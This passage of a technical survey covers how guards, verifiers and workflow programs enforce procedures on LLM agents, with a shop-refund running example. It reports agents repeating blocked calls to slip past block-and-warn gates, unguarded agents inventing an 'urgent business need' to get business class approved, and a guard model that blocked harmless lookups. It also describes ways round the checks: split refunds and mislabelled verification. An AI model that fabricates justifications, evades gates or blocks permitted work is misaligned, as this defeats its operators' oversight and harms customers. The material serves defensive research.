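In the other two settings, AgentLTL checks each call before it runs. *Block-and-warn* stops a call that breaks a rule and explains the problem, but if the agent's next call is identical, it lets the call through as a deliberate override. *Soft-block* doesn't allow overrides, and it ends the run after three violations of the same rule. Neither setting can enforce obligations in advance, so AgentLTL checks them at the end of the run.

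| Model | Compliance: baseline | Compliance: block-and-warn | Compliance: soft-block | Right answers: baseline | Right answers: block-and-warn | Right answers: soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
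| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models. It also lowered accuracy for five, and the small average gain came entirely from Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Elkoussy and Perez call soft-block the worst setting for four models, but by their figures it is the worst for three on compliance and for five on accuracy. An agent that would have recovered from its mistakes can't do so once the run ends.

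The researchers have no general explanation for when enforcement helps. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's drop from 94.4% to 71.1% is perhaps the easiest result to understand. The model already got the right answers in its own order, and the gate kept interrupting it to enforce a different one. The gate's rules were also unusually strict because the researchers had generated them from the correct solution to each task. A shop's rules would cover a few important steps and let the agent do the rest in any order.

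Agents repeated a blocked call in only about 2.4% of roughly 135,000 interventions. Even so, over 3,000 calls went through despite a rule against them, and a refund to an unverified customer could go through the same way. Block-and-warn is a sensible choice for rules about efficiency or tidiness, but the identity rule needs a gate that keeps blocking the call however often the agent repeats it.

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, compared enforcement with giving an agent information or instructions. Their agents managed projects in which users requested steps out of order, cancelled some and mentioned finished ones again. Given only the conversation, and with no reasoning before each turn, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters completed 38% of projects without an error. This rose to 55% with an accurate checklist, 84% with an instruction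 each turn about what the checklist implied, and 98% with a gate that also blocked wrong actions. In one run, the agent noted that the checklist marked a step as done and then repeated the step.

When the model reasoned before each turn, the gate no longer had a significant advantage over the instructions. In another test, the agent had to recognise from a user's free text that a task was due. The software sometimes got this wrong, and enforcing its output made a smaller model do worse than it did with the conversation alone. A gate therefore helps most when agents break a rule often and software can reliably detect the violations from the record. Violations of the identity rule can be reliably detected this way, at least if verification is a separate tool call.

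### Training on the compliance score

An agent that rarely breaks the rules also rarely meets the gate. To train such an agent, Elkoussy and Perez rewarded the steps as well as the answer, which DeepSeek had not done with R1-Zero. The reward was

*R* = 0.5 *C* + 0.25 *A* + 0.25 *e*^(−*d*),

where *C* is the compliance score, *A* is 1 for a right answer (0.1 for a wrong one in the right format), and *d* is the number of edits that would turn the agent's calls into the correct ones, with half an edit for a right tool with wrong arguments.

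A careful refund earns 1. The run that skips verification has *C* ≈ 0.56 and *A* = 1, and it is one call short, so *d* = 1. Its reward is

0.5 × 0.56 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.37 ≈ 0.62.

When both runs occur in the same group of attempts, training now favours the careful one.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 300 examples of 3 to 8 calls each. On the full benchmark, which has much longer procedures, its share of correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2% and its compliance from 0.562 to 0.775. Its average number of calls per task fell from 50.5 to 9.1. Before training, it had often cycled through its tools without making progress.

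The gains carried over to procedures the model had not practised. On 39 tasks from two patterns that the researchers had held back from training, right answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and compliance from 0.628 to 0.803. On 39 tasks with renamed tools, right answers rose by the same 38.5 points. The model had probably learned something general about following a procedure rather than memorising sequences of tool names. The shop might therefore be able to rename a step without retraining its agent, although changing what the procedure requires is a harder test.

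The model still struggled with nested loops after training. On the pattern that combines them with branching, it gave no right answers either before or after training. A model learns as little from attempts that all fail in much the same way as it does from attempts that all succeed. On a simpler nested loop, its score fell from six right answers out of seven to one. Elkoussy and Perez explain that the untrained model had passed with very short runs that skipped the loop, while the trained model attempted the whole loop and got it wrong.

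These results come from one small model and artificial tools, and it is unclear whether larger models would gain as much. An average compliance of 0.8 also does not guarantee that the model follows the rules. A shop could use such training to reduce blocked calls while keeping the gate for the most important rules.

### When stopping does harm

Blocking a call is safest before the agent has done anything irreversible. If the gate stops the $240 refund because nobody has verified the customer, the customer waits and the shop loses nothing. But if the agent has already paid the refund and then tries to log the wrong amount, the gate blocks the log entry. If the agent makes the same mistake twice more, soft-block ends the run, leaving the refund paid but unrecorded. Elkoussy and Perez warn of this danger but could not measure it because their arithmetic tools had no lasting effects.

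In some settings, stopping is itself dangerous. One of the rules that o1 wrote for AgentSpec made a self-driving car stop suddenly whenever it detected an obstacle within five metres. The researchers' own rule took effect at ten metres and adjusted the distances for following, yielding and overtaking.

A gate that acts earlier has more options. ProbGuard, the system from which the countdown above comes, estimates the risk of a future violation from past runs. It reduces each moment of a run to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen, and counts how often each combination leads to each other one. From these counts it calculates

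*P*(no violation from here on | current state),

and intervenes when the result falls below a threshold. In one example the threshold is 0.9. The robot plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on, the estimate drops to 0.86, and ProbGuard adds a warning to the model's prompt, which gives the robot a chance to turn off the stove first.

In tests with household robots, these warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the robots still completed 80.4% as many tasks as they did without monitoring. Halting the robots reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but they completed fewer tasks than with warnings. In simulated driving, ProbGuard predicted violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead with no false alarms. The driving models were built from only 30 recorded runs per scenario, well below the number required for the method's statistical guarantee, so these results are useful estimates without that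 guarantee. A prediction also can't replace the gate on refunds, because the agent shouldn't pay someone it hasn't verified, even when the predicted chance of compliance is 95%.

The shop can avoid much of the danger by requiring the agent to open a log entry before the refund and mark it as paid afterwards. The gate can then enforce the prohibition "never refund without an open entry". If a run stops halfway, the entry stays marked "pending", so the staff know where to look. If a step after the refund keeps failing, the gate should hand it to a person or complete it itself instead of ending the run. Reversing the refund is a last resort, because the bank may not be able to recover money the customer has already withdrawn.

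## From a written manual to a guard that blocks and guides

Agent-C and AgentSpec enforce rules already written in a formal language. A company's refund procedure, however, is usually a few pages of prose for human staff, and translating it into formal rules, called formalisation, is hard even for experts. A gate can also reject a call without guidance on what to do instead, and the agent may then give up or repeat the call until its run ends.

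Anand and colleagues built MENTOR, which addresses both problems. It translates the manual automatically, and when it blocks a call, it suggests one that the manual allows. They tested it on travel booking and other jobs.

### Guards that only block

Anand and colleagues compared MENTOR with three other guards. In one task, a user asks for a business-class seat on a 90-minute flight. The manual forbids business class on flights under six hours unless there is an urgent business need, so the agent should book economy. AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but suggested no alternative, and in 5 runs the agent never booked a flight. Unguarded agents often made up an urgent business need after the booking tool's rejection mentioned the exception.

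DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether actions comply with written rules, caused a worse stall. It blocked 50 calls in a row by Google's small Gemma 4 model, including harmless lookups, on the grounds that the agent needed the user's confirmation first. The manual required confirmation only before certain booking changes. DynaGuard's input included the calls that had run but not the ones it had blocked, so it had no evidence that the agent was stuck. On 47 "Operations" tasks, such as installing software, DynaGuard cut the small Qwen3 model's success rate from 62% to 34%.

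Progent has a language model write rules that ordinary code then enforces. Its rules checked each call's arguments but not earlier calls. The Operations manual allows an installation only after certain checks on the software, so `install_software` should go from blocked to allowed partway through a run. Across all the runs in that set, a call went from blocked to allowed only once.

### Translating the manual

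MENTOR translates each manual once, using three language models. The *translator* writes formal rules from the manual and the list of tools. The *evaluator* reads the same manual, writes test traces and labels each one as compliant or not. Ordinary software then applies the rules to the traces and reports every disagreement with the labels. The translator either revises its rules or contests the label by citing the manual, and the *orchestrator* settles any remaining disputes. The loop ends when the rules and labels agree, or after a fixed number of rounds.

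The result consists of LTL formulas for the order of calls and for obligations, and constraints on the arguments of individual calls. MENTOR tracks each route, customer or order separately, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking to Montreal.

Agreement between the models is some evidence that the rules are right, but it isn't proof, as Anand and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the translator enforces the shop's $200 limit with a rule that checks the `amount` in each call, and the evaluator tests it with single refunds of $150 and $240. Every verdict matches, so the loop ends. The agent can now refund the $240 coat in two parts of $120 without asking anyone. A supervisor who knew why the limit exists would add the parts together, but both models may overlook split refunds because the manual doesn't mention them.

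### A game against the environment

To determine the consequences of each tool call, MENTOR turns the LTL formulas into a game on a finite graph. The agent moves by making a call, and the environment moves by returning a result. Each position records what the rest of the run must still satisfy. At each of the agent's positions, software then marks which calls are *unsafe* and which are *progressing*. An unsafe call breaks a rule immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable. A progressing call brings the agent closer to fulfilling an open duty. The agent is free to make calls that are neither.

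Agent-C also rejects calls that leave no way to comply, but it does not identify the calls that would make progress. MENTOR draws its advice from those calls.

The paper's main example has three rules. The agent must check the distance before any booking. It may not book a flight for a trip under 500 km. It may book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. The first two rules, and the duty to book something, become

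¬(*train* ∨ *flight*) W *distance checked*,

G(*short trip* → G ¬*flight*),

F(*train confirmed* ∨ *flight confirmed*).

The third becomes a constraint on an argument of the flight booking:

*class* = business → (*urgent reason* ∧ *no economy seat*).

A user asks for business-class travel from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason. With MENTOR, the run goes like this:

```
1. book_train(Toronto, Chicago)                   blocked
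2. book_flight(Toronto, Chicago)                  blocked
3. check_distance(Toronto, Chicago)               -> 700 km
4. book_flight(Toronto, Chicago, class=business)  blocked
5. book_flight(Toronto, Chicago, class=economy)   -> confirmed
```

At the start, both bookings are unsafe because the agent has not checked the distance. Ending the task is also unsafe because the user has no booking yet. The distance check is progressing, so MENTOR recommends it. At 700 km, flights are permitted. The call in step 4 satisfies the LTL formulas but breaks the constraint on business class. MENTOR therefore uses Z3, the solver that Agent-C uses, to find a value that would satisfy the constraint, and suggests the same flight in economy. After step 5, the duty to book is fulfilled and the agent can finish.

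Neither the formulas nor the solver can handle ordinary text, so before the first call a *labeller*, another language model, converts the user's request into the structured record `request_travel(Toronto, Chicago, class=business, urgent=false)`. When a tool replies in prose, the labeller chooses at most one label, such as "500 km or more", from a short list. Once the labels are set, MENTOR's verdicts are deterministic.

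### Advice and masking

MENTOR can return its verdict as a message in place of the tool's result. In step 1, the agent receives the rule it was about to break and the call to make first, `check_distance`, with its arguments filled in. If a call is allowed but duties remain open, MENTOR runs the call and adds a reminder.

Weaker models don't always follow the advice. In one task, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had to treat a patient who was low in magnesium. MENTOR blocked its call to hand over milk and returned advice to check the inventory first. The model tried other calls, repeated the blocked one, and ended the run with the patient untreated.

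For models whose token probabilities are accessible, MENTOR can instead change what the agent writes, by masking. If *p*(τ) is the probability of token τ while the model is naming a tool or filling in an argument, the new value is

- 0, if the token would complete an unsafe argument value or could lead only to unsafe tool names;
- *p*(τ) + η*b*, if it continues a progressing call;
- *p*(τ), otherwise,

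and the software then rescales the results. In the tests η was 0.5, and *b* starts at 1 and grows at each step where the agent doesn't make the progressing call. Suppose that Llama begins a tool name with "book" 70% of the time, "check" 20% and "search" 10%, and only "check" leads to a progressing call. Masking "book" and boosting "check" leaves weights of 0.7 and 0.1, so the model now writes "check" 87.5% of the time. In the patient task, masking prevented the premature handover. Llama checked the inventory, found cheese and treated the patient.

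MENTOR still checks each finished call, because it masks arguments one at a time and two values that are acceptable separately can form a forbidden combination. In most of the tests, MENTOR blocked the agent from ending a task with a duty still open only during the first 25 calls. After that, the agent could end the task anyway, but the prohibitions still applied.

### How much MENTOR helps

The main measure is pass^5, the share of tasks that the agent got right in all five independent runs. The table gives it for two commercial models on four sets of tasks, with MENTOR delivering its verdicts as messages. The last two sets are adapted from τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark on which Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C.

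| Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini | With MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| τ²-retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| τ²-airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

The standard errors are between 5 and 8 percentage points, so Haiku's rise from 23% to 26% on τ²-retail could be chance. But the share of tasks that Haiku got right at least once in five runs rose from 42% to 60%. For GPT-5.4 mini, that share barely moved (61% to 63%) while pass^5 nearly doubled. MENTOR seems to have enabled Haiku to do new tasks some of the time, and to have made GPT-5.4 mini more consistent at tasks it could already do, which is the improvement a shop would prefer.

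The weakest models gained the most. On a separate set of banking tasks, MENTOR's advice raised the share that Llama 3.1 completed in all five runs from 0% to 76%. The guards that only block did worse than MENTOR in most comparisons. An exception was Alibaba's Qwen3.6 on Operations, which succeeded in 84% of single runs with AgentSpec and 79% with MENTOR. In that test, AgentSpec's rules also came from MENTOR's translation loop.

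The paper reports inconsistent scores for the unguarded agents. Qwen3's pass^5 on Operations is 45% in the main results and 28% in a later comparison. With MENTOR, Qwen3 reached at least 60% in both, so the improvement looks real, but its size is uncertain.

### When the translator or the labeller is weak

Anand and colleagues changed the translating model but kept the same agents. With rules from Claude Opus 5, Llama got 38% of Operations tasks right three times out of three. This fell to 9% with rules from a Claude Sonnet model and rose to 47% with rules from GPT-5.5. On τ²-retail, however, GPT-5.5's rules left Llama at 9%, while Opus 5's rules raised it to 28%. A company therefore can't assume that a translating model with a good general reputation will write rules that suit its manual.

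The labeller mattered even more on Sneaky Sasquatch, the set that includes the magnesium patient. Qwen3 got 80% of the tasks right in all three runs when GPT-4.1 did the labelling, 70% with the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini, and between 2% and 7% with each of five open models. Without a guard, Qwen3 got 33% right in all five runs, a harder test than three, so MENTOR with a bad labeller did much worse than no guard. On τ²-retail, the choice of labeller made little difference.

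This is cheap to fix. The researchers trained a small open model on GPT-4.1's labels from other domains, and Qwen3 then reached 68%. Using GPT-4.1 as the labeller cost at most 1.2 cents per task.

### Verifying a plan before the first call

MENTOR advises the agent one call at a time. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a complete plan and prove that the plan follows the rules before calling any tool. The plan is a graph of steps with a condition on each branch, and the program verifier Dafny checks three things about it.

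The first is that every call satisfies the tool's requirements. Let Σ(*s*) be everything the plan has established by step *s*, let *g* be the condition on the branch it takes, and let *P* be what the tool requires. Dafny must prove that

Σ(*s*) ∧ *g* → *P*.

The second is that the plan can't get stuck. Its branches at each step must cover every possible case:

Σ(*s*) → *g*₁ ∨ *g*₂ ∨ … ∨ *g*ₙ.

A plan that cancelled bookings less than 24 hours old and refused to cancel those more than 24 hours old would fail this check because it doesn't cover a booking exactly 24 hours old.

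The third is that every path through the plan obeys the company's policy. In the paper's example, an airline lets the agent cancel a reservation only after confirming that none of its flights has departed. The agent's plan looks up the reservation, checks the age of the booking and cancels. Dafny finds a path that reaches the cancellation without checking the flights, so it rejects the plan and returns the error to the agent, which can retry up to eight times. Soteria also supplies verified plans for standard procedures such as a cancellation, which the agent can insert as single steps. With these, 65 of 68 plans passed, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

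The agent can still depart from its plan, and if no plan passes verification, Soteria uses a partly verified one. A gate therefore also checks each call. If the gate blocks a call, the agent sees the remaining steps of the plan and can continue from there.

The next table compares Soteria with the best of four alternatives (no guard, AgentSpec, NeMo Guardrails and another rule checker) by the share of τ²-bench tasks that each model completed without breaking a rule.

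| Model | Airline: best alternative | Airline: Soteria | Retail: best alternative | Retail: Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 50.0% | 60.0% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% | 62.0% | 38.6% | 45.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 70.0% | 31.6% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% | 88.0% | 46.5% | 90.4% |

Over 207 tasks, including 43 that involve files and documents, no run with Soteria broke a rule. The gate was responsible for this. With verified plans but no gate, GPT-5.4 mini broke a rule on 20% of the airline tasks and Gemini on 42%. Adding the gate also raised Gemini's success from 38% to 62%, so blocking helped a lot when the agent had a plan to return to.

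As with Agent-C, the perfect record shows only that the runs satisfied the formulas. A language model drafted the formulas, and the researchers then spent a few hours per benchmark checking them against the policy. He and colleagues report that while auditing the results, they corrected some wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones. Anyone who deployed the first version would have had a gate with those errors, and their own reports would have shown no violations.

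Soteria also raised the average cost for Claude Opus 4.6 on the airline tasks from $0.32 to $0.80, mainly because the agent writes a new plan each time the user replies. On the file tasks, where one plan is enough, it lowered the cost from $0.97 to $0.43.

### Guiding a conversation

Some procedures consist mostly of conversation. When a customer's phone has no signal, a support agent may have to ask the customer to change a setting, wait for the result and then suggest the next step. The customer makes the changes, so a gate on the agent's tool calls may have nothing to check. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) found that rules about the order of steps made up 54.0% of τ²-bench's telecom policy, but only 4.7% of its airline policy and 3.6% of its retail policy.

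PolicyGuide has GPT-5.4 convert the manual into a workflow graph in advance. Before each reply to the customer, a second model, the verifier, starts from its last recorded position in the graph and moves forward until it reaches a step that hasn't happened yet. It then inserts advice about that step into the agent's context. Ordinary code stores the position, so the agent doesn't have to track it.

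PolicyGuard, an earlier system by the same researchers, also uses a second model but checks only calls that change data. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, the share of tasks completed in all four runs changed as follows.

| Tasks | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The benefit is largest where the order of steps matters most. The small difference on retail is not statistically significant. Kang and colleagues had two people work out the required order of steps for 40 telecom tasks. On those tasks, the agent reached the right result by the right steps in 56.2% of runs with PolicyGuide, 17.5% without a guard, and 13.1% with PolicyGuard.

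Giving the graph to the agent worked much less well than using a separate verifier. The agent didn't follow the procedure reliably even when it had all of it in a clear format. On the 40 telecom tasks, the agent completed 32.5% in all four runs with the graph in its prompt, compared with 67.5% with the verifier and 25.0% with neither. On retail, having the graph in the prompt lowered the figure from 57.5% to 35.0%.

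PolicyGuide advises more than it enforces. When the agent attempts a change that the graph doesn't yet permit, the software removes the call and has the verifier explain what is missing. It then switches this protection off until the customer's next message, so the call goes through if the agent immediately repeats it, as with AgentLTL's block-and-warn setting. If the verifier fails with an error, the agent carries on without it. Kang and colleagues prove that even a perfect verifier can guarantee that the agent follows the procedure only if it runs before every action that could be the first departure, and PolicyGuide's verifier runs less often than that. For the refund, a shop could use PolicyGuide to guide the conversation and a strict gate to protect the payment.

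### What share of a policy software can enforce

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* went through three written policies and asked which rules ordinary code could enforce with certainty.

| Policy | Enforceable rules |
|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 42 of 51 |
| Voice assistant in a car | 17 of 18 |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 |

This comes to 93 of 126 rules, or 74%. Of these, 88 needed only simple measures, such as checking a call's arguments against a database or showing the user a fixed confirmation box. The other five needed temporal logic or tracking of where information goes. That number is low partly because of which policies were chosen, since the airline's has few ordered steps. A telecom manual would probably need these methods much more. Also, the original benchmark had no medical policy, so language models wrote one.

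Code couldn't enforce the rules about tone, making things up, common sense and following a set procedure. A gate can easily enforce the order of the refund steps, but some procedures take place entirely in conversation, so there is no tool call to block. In the paper's example, an airline agent must ask for the user's details before the details of the trip. A developer could enforce this order by splitting the job between two agents and starting the second when the first has finished.

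Developers can also replace a vague rule with a crude one that code can enforce. The airline's rule allows the agent to offer compensation only when the customer explicitly asks for it. Code could instead block compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation", but most customers with a fair claim would never send that exact reply.

When the researchers enforced as many of the rules as they could, the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. The in-car assistant's success rate rose from 59% to 72%. Agents stalled in MENTOR's tests, but here the error messages explained which rule a blocked call would have broken and why, and the agents often used this to find a permitted alternative. A good error message may provide much of the benefit of a plan when the procedure is short.

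### Rules that come out too strict or too loose

The researchers coded 23 of the medical policy's 88 rules by hand. The 88 include rules that an agent's actions couldn't affect. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, automated the coding. One model writes rules in Cedar, an Amazon language for specifying who may do what. Cedar's tools then check for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that can never apply, and another model checks whether the rules match the policy's meaning. The first model revises its rules until they pass.

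Mondl and colleagues applied the resulting Cedar rules to recordings of agents doing medical-records tasks. On the ordinary tasks, which were not designed to provoke violations, the rules blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record. The researchers treat a high block rate as a sign of broad coverage, but it could equally mean that the rules are too strict. Two rules did much of the blocking, one requiring the agent to restate the patient's identity before a change and the other requiring confirmation. The agents may have skipped those steps, but the researchers did not measure how many tasks an agent could still finish under the rules. They do warn that developers tend to switch off protections that interfere too often.

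Cedar also evaluates each request separately, with no record of earlier ones, so it can't express "verify before refund" by itself. As with AgentSpec, other code would have to supply `identity_verified`. The researchers plan to add ordering rules later.

*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) translates laboratory safety rules into checks on a robot's actions. One rule forbids mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, because the two produce toxic chlorine gas. LabGuard turns this rule into six fields: the type of rule, the substances, the actions it covers (pouring, transferring and mixing), the condition to check, the severity and the response. Before the robot pours, software checks what the destination container already holds, and can allow, modify or block the action.

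The researchers collected 203 rules from safety manuals, chemical databases and experts, then expanded them with paraphrases to 812 examples for training a small model. On rules from a source it hadn't trained on, the model was fairly good at identifying which actions a rule covers, scoring 79.4 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and extra actions. It reproduced the rule's condition exactly only 23.1% of the time, and a check with the wrong condition can allow an unsafe action even if it covers the right actions. Some of the other conditions may have meant the same thing in different words, but a more lenient comparison still gave only 36.7%.

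In simulation, the robots' rate of unsafe events was 39.5% with checks written by the model before training, 34.2% with rules extracted using simple text patterns, and 23.8% with checks written by the full trained system. Even the lowest rate is far too high for a real laboratory, so a chemist would still have to review every rule before a robot relied on it.

### "Identity confirmed"

Even a perfect formula depends on the facts that software feeds into it. Suppose the shop's `verify_identity` tool passes each request to an outside service that replies in prose, and a labeller reads the reply:

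```
1. verify_identity(customer="C-481")
     -> "Name and address match. No security code entered."
     label: identity confirmed
2. lookup_order(order="A-1097")                    allowed
3. check_eligibility(order="A-1097")               allowed
4. request_approval(order="A-1097", amount=240)    allowed
5. issue_refund(order="A-1097", amount=240)        allowed
```

The rule is ¬*refund* W *verified*, and the labeller marked *verified* as true at step 1, so Z3 and Dafny would both confirm that the trace complies. But the customer got $240 by giving only a name and an address. The labeller made the same mistake that the agent in the first section made in its chain of thought, and the gate accepts the resulting label as true.

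If 500 of 10,000 refund requests come from people who fail verification, and the labeller wrongly confirms 1% of those, the gate gives 5 of them refunds. A better formula would not change that number. The labeller's mistakes can also block genuine customers, but they are likely to complain.

Customers can also lie to the agent. PolicyGuide's verifier accepts a fact about eligibility only if a tool result confirms it, but it takes the customer's choices and consent from their messages. Kang and colleagues tested this with simulated customers who made false claims to get forbidden changes. These customers succeeded in 8.7% of attempts against PolicyGuide, 12.5% against PolicyGuard and 20.0% with no guard. The verifier is a language model, so it still makes mistakes when applying the rule.

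The shop can take the labeller out of the identity rule by having `verify_identity` compare the security code and return only true or false. The gate can also check amounts, dates and order numbers without the labeller. Consent is harder, because a customer who writes "fine, I suppose, if there's no other way" may or may not have agreed to a refund in store credit. The shop can show a button for that decision, or accept that a model will sometimes misread the answer.

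## Putting the order of steps in a program or graph

The guards described so far let the agent choose its next call, then block or correct that call. A developer can instead write a program that controls the order of steps, makes the calls, and uses the model only for particular judgements, such as what a customer wants or whether a policy covers a case.

### The refund as a program

The shop's procedure fits in a few lines of pseudocode. `ask_model` sends the model a question with the material it needs and returns the answer. The model has no tools. The model judges eligibility because the return policy makes exceptions, such as for coats that arrived damaged.

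```
def refund(customer, message):
    order_id = ask_model("Which order is this about?", message)
    if not verify_identity(customer):
        return pass_to_staff(message)
    order = lookup_order(order_id)
    if order.owner != customer:
        return pass_to_staff(message)
    eligible = ask_model("Does the policy cover this? yes/no",
                         return_policy, order, message)
    if eligible != "yes":
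        return ask_model("Explain the refusal", order)
    if order.amount > 200 and not request_approval(order):
        return pass_to_staff(message)
    issue_refund(order)
    log_refund(order)
    return ask_model("Confirm the refund", order)
```

No answer from the model can make this program refund an unverified customer or skip the supervisor's approval for the $240 coat. The program also meets the logging obligation by calling `log_refund` right after `issue_refund`, which a gate that only blocks calls cannot do. A crash between those two calls would leave the refund unlogged, so the shop should still open a pending log entry before issuing the refund.

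The model can still get its judgements wrong. If it misjudges eligibility in 2% of 10,000 requests, the shop makes 200 wrong decisions, even though every step runs in the right order. The model may also pick the wrong one of two orders that the customer mentions, or promise something false in the final reply. Customers can influence these judgements because the model has to read their messages to make them. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that such manipulation works even if the model never mistakes the message for an instruction. For example, a customer might use a moving story to convince the model that an undamaged coat was damaged.

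But the program limits the harm from a wrong "yes", because it sends money only to the verified owner of the order, and a supervisor sees any amount above $200.

### States and transitions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *StateFlow*, put the order of steps in a state machine, the kind of program that also controls traffic lights. The task is always in one state, and each state has its own short instructions for the model and its own tool calls. A transition function

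δ: *S* × Γ\* → *S*

takes the current state and the messages so far, and returns the next state. To answer a question about a database, for example, the machine lists the tables, then has the model inspect one, write a query and check the result. An error message sends it to a separate state for handling errors.

A transition can be a fixed rule that checks a tool's result for certain text, or the developer can let the model decide when to move on. The shop should use a fixed rule for identity, moving on only when `verify_identity` returns "verified". If the model decides whether the customer seems verified, it can move on at the wrong time even though the graph puts the steps in the right order.

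On 1,034 database questions, GPT-3.5 succeeded 50.7% of the time with a ReAct prompt and 63.7% with the state machine, at about a fifth of the cost. The saving came mainly from shorter prompts, since ReAct sent 2,043 tokens of instructions and examples with every call, while each state used at most 400. On ALFWorld, a text-based household game, the state machine raised the success rate from 55.5% to 83.3%.

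Some of the gain on the database questions came from the better procedure itself, rather than from using a state machine to enforce it. When the researchers rewrote ReAct's examples to show the improved order of steps, GPT-3.5 reached 57.7% without a state machine, about half of the full improvement. The same rewrite lowered GPT-4's score from 60.2% to 57.9%, while the state machine raised it to 69.3%.

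This only works if software executes the graph. In *Beyond Generalist LLMs*, Borman, Wandabwa and colleagues (2026) used a system that turned ten business procedures, drawn as diagrams in the standard BPMN format, into tools and written instructions for ReAct agents. Each diagram allowed exactly one path for each input, but the agents followed the procedure in only 54.7% of runs. Their most common error was leaving out a required call, as it was for agents built by general coding assistants. The language model that judged adherence was not quite consistent, since a separate count found that 57.7% of runs made exactly the right calls in the right order.

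Borman and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary software could have executed these diagrams directly. They chose agents because agents can handle corrected inputs and changes of plan, and because staff who don't program can edit written instructions. These advantages are real, but an agent that departs from a fixed procedure nearly half the time has a serious drawback.

### Procedures written as code

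In *Blueprint First, Model Second*, Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba had experts write procedures as ordinary source code, which an engine runs much like the refund program above. One of these programs diagnoses servers that run out of memory. A key step copies the server's memory to a file, which freezes the server for a moment, so the program takes this step only after the server has stopped receiving users' traffic. About six incidents a quarter involved copying memory from a live server before the developers added that condition, and none did afterwards.

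The program calls the model twice per incident, once to explain the cause and once to suggest a fix, and a person reviews every report. Engineers accept about 60% of the reports unchanged. A similar program for crashes in a phone app reduced false reports from about 30% to 8%, mainly by stopping when it could not find the faulty code. In those cases, a free-running agent used to invent a plausible cause. These are the company's operating figures, not results from controlled experiments, but a program that checks for live traffic explains the first result well enough.

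Their benchmark results are harder to interpret. On TravelPlanner, a trip-planning benchmark, Qiu and colleagues report that 35.56% of their system's plans met every requirement, compared with 18.00% for the best rival and 10.40% for ReAct. They describe these as shares of 1,000 test tasks. But 35.56% matches 64 out of 180, and the benchmark's separate validation set has 180 tasks. The system's other whole-plan scores are also fractions of 180, so it may have been tested on different tasks from its rivals. The paper also reports only 11 violations of common-sense rules, although 45.56% of the system's plans broke at least one such rule.

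A fairer comparison tested every method on the same 100 tasks and gave the other methods all the program's rules as written instructions. They scored between 17.0 and 24.5, and the program scored 37.2. The scale is unclear, because applying the paper's formula for these scores to its main results for the program gives about 71. Still, the ranking supports the idea that enforcing a rule in code works better than stating it. For example, the program keeps a list of restaurants already in the plan and removes them from the choices, so it never repeats one.

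A program can also check each answer from the model before using it. Thompson (2025), in *Managing the Stochastic*, describes a workflow whose state *s* changes only when an answer passes:

*T*(*s*, fail) = *s*.

After a failure, the program stays at the same step and retries with the error message, much as DSPy does. With 13 small models on three programming tasks, this raised the success rate by up to 66 percentage points, at 1.2 to 2.1 times the cost. The method suits programming because software can test code. The shop could use software to check that an order number exists, but not whether a coat arrived damaged.

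### Customers who leave the script

Customers don't always follow the order written into a program. Someone asking for a refund may stop to ask about delivery times, or decide halfway through to exchange the coat. The shop's six steps need five arrows if each step leads only to the next. Allowing a jump from any step to any other would take 6 × 5 = 30 arrows, and the developer would have to decide what each one means.

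Shi, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *FLOWAGENT*, leave the conversation to the model but give each step a list of steps that must come first. For the shop, part of that list might be:

```
- name: issue_refund
  pre: [verify_identity, check_eligibility]
- name: confirm_refund_to_customer
  pre: [issue_refund]
```

The model reads the rest of the procedure as a mixture of ordinary language and code. Before each decision, software shows the model which steps are not yet available, and afterward the software rejects any step whose requirements are unmet. It works like a gate on tool calls and also covers replies, so it can stop the agent from announcing a refund it hasn't made. But replies that the agent labels as answers to general questions have no requirements, so they could presumably still contain the false announcement.

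The researchers tested GPT-4o on simulated conversations from three collections. In some, the user changed their mind, skipped ahead or avoided a question. The table gives the share of conversations in which the agent met the user's main goals, with the best of three ReAct versions for comparison.

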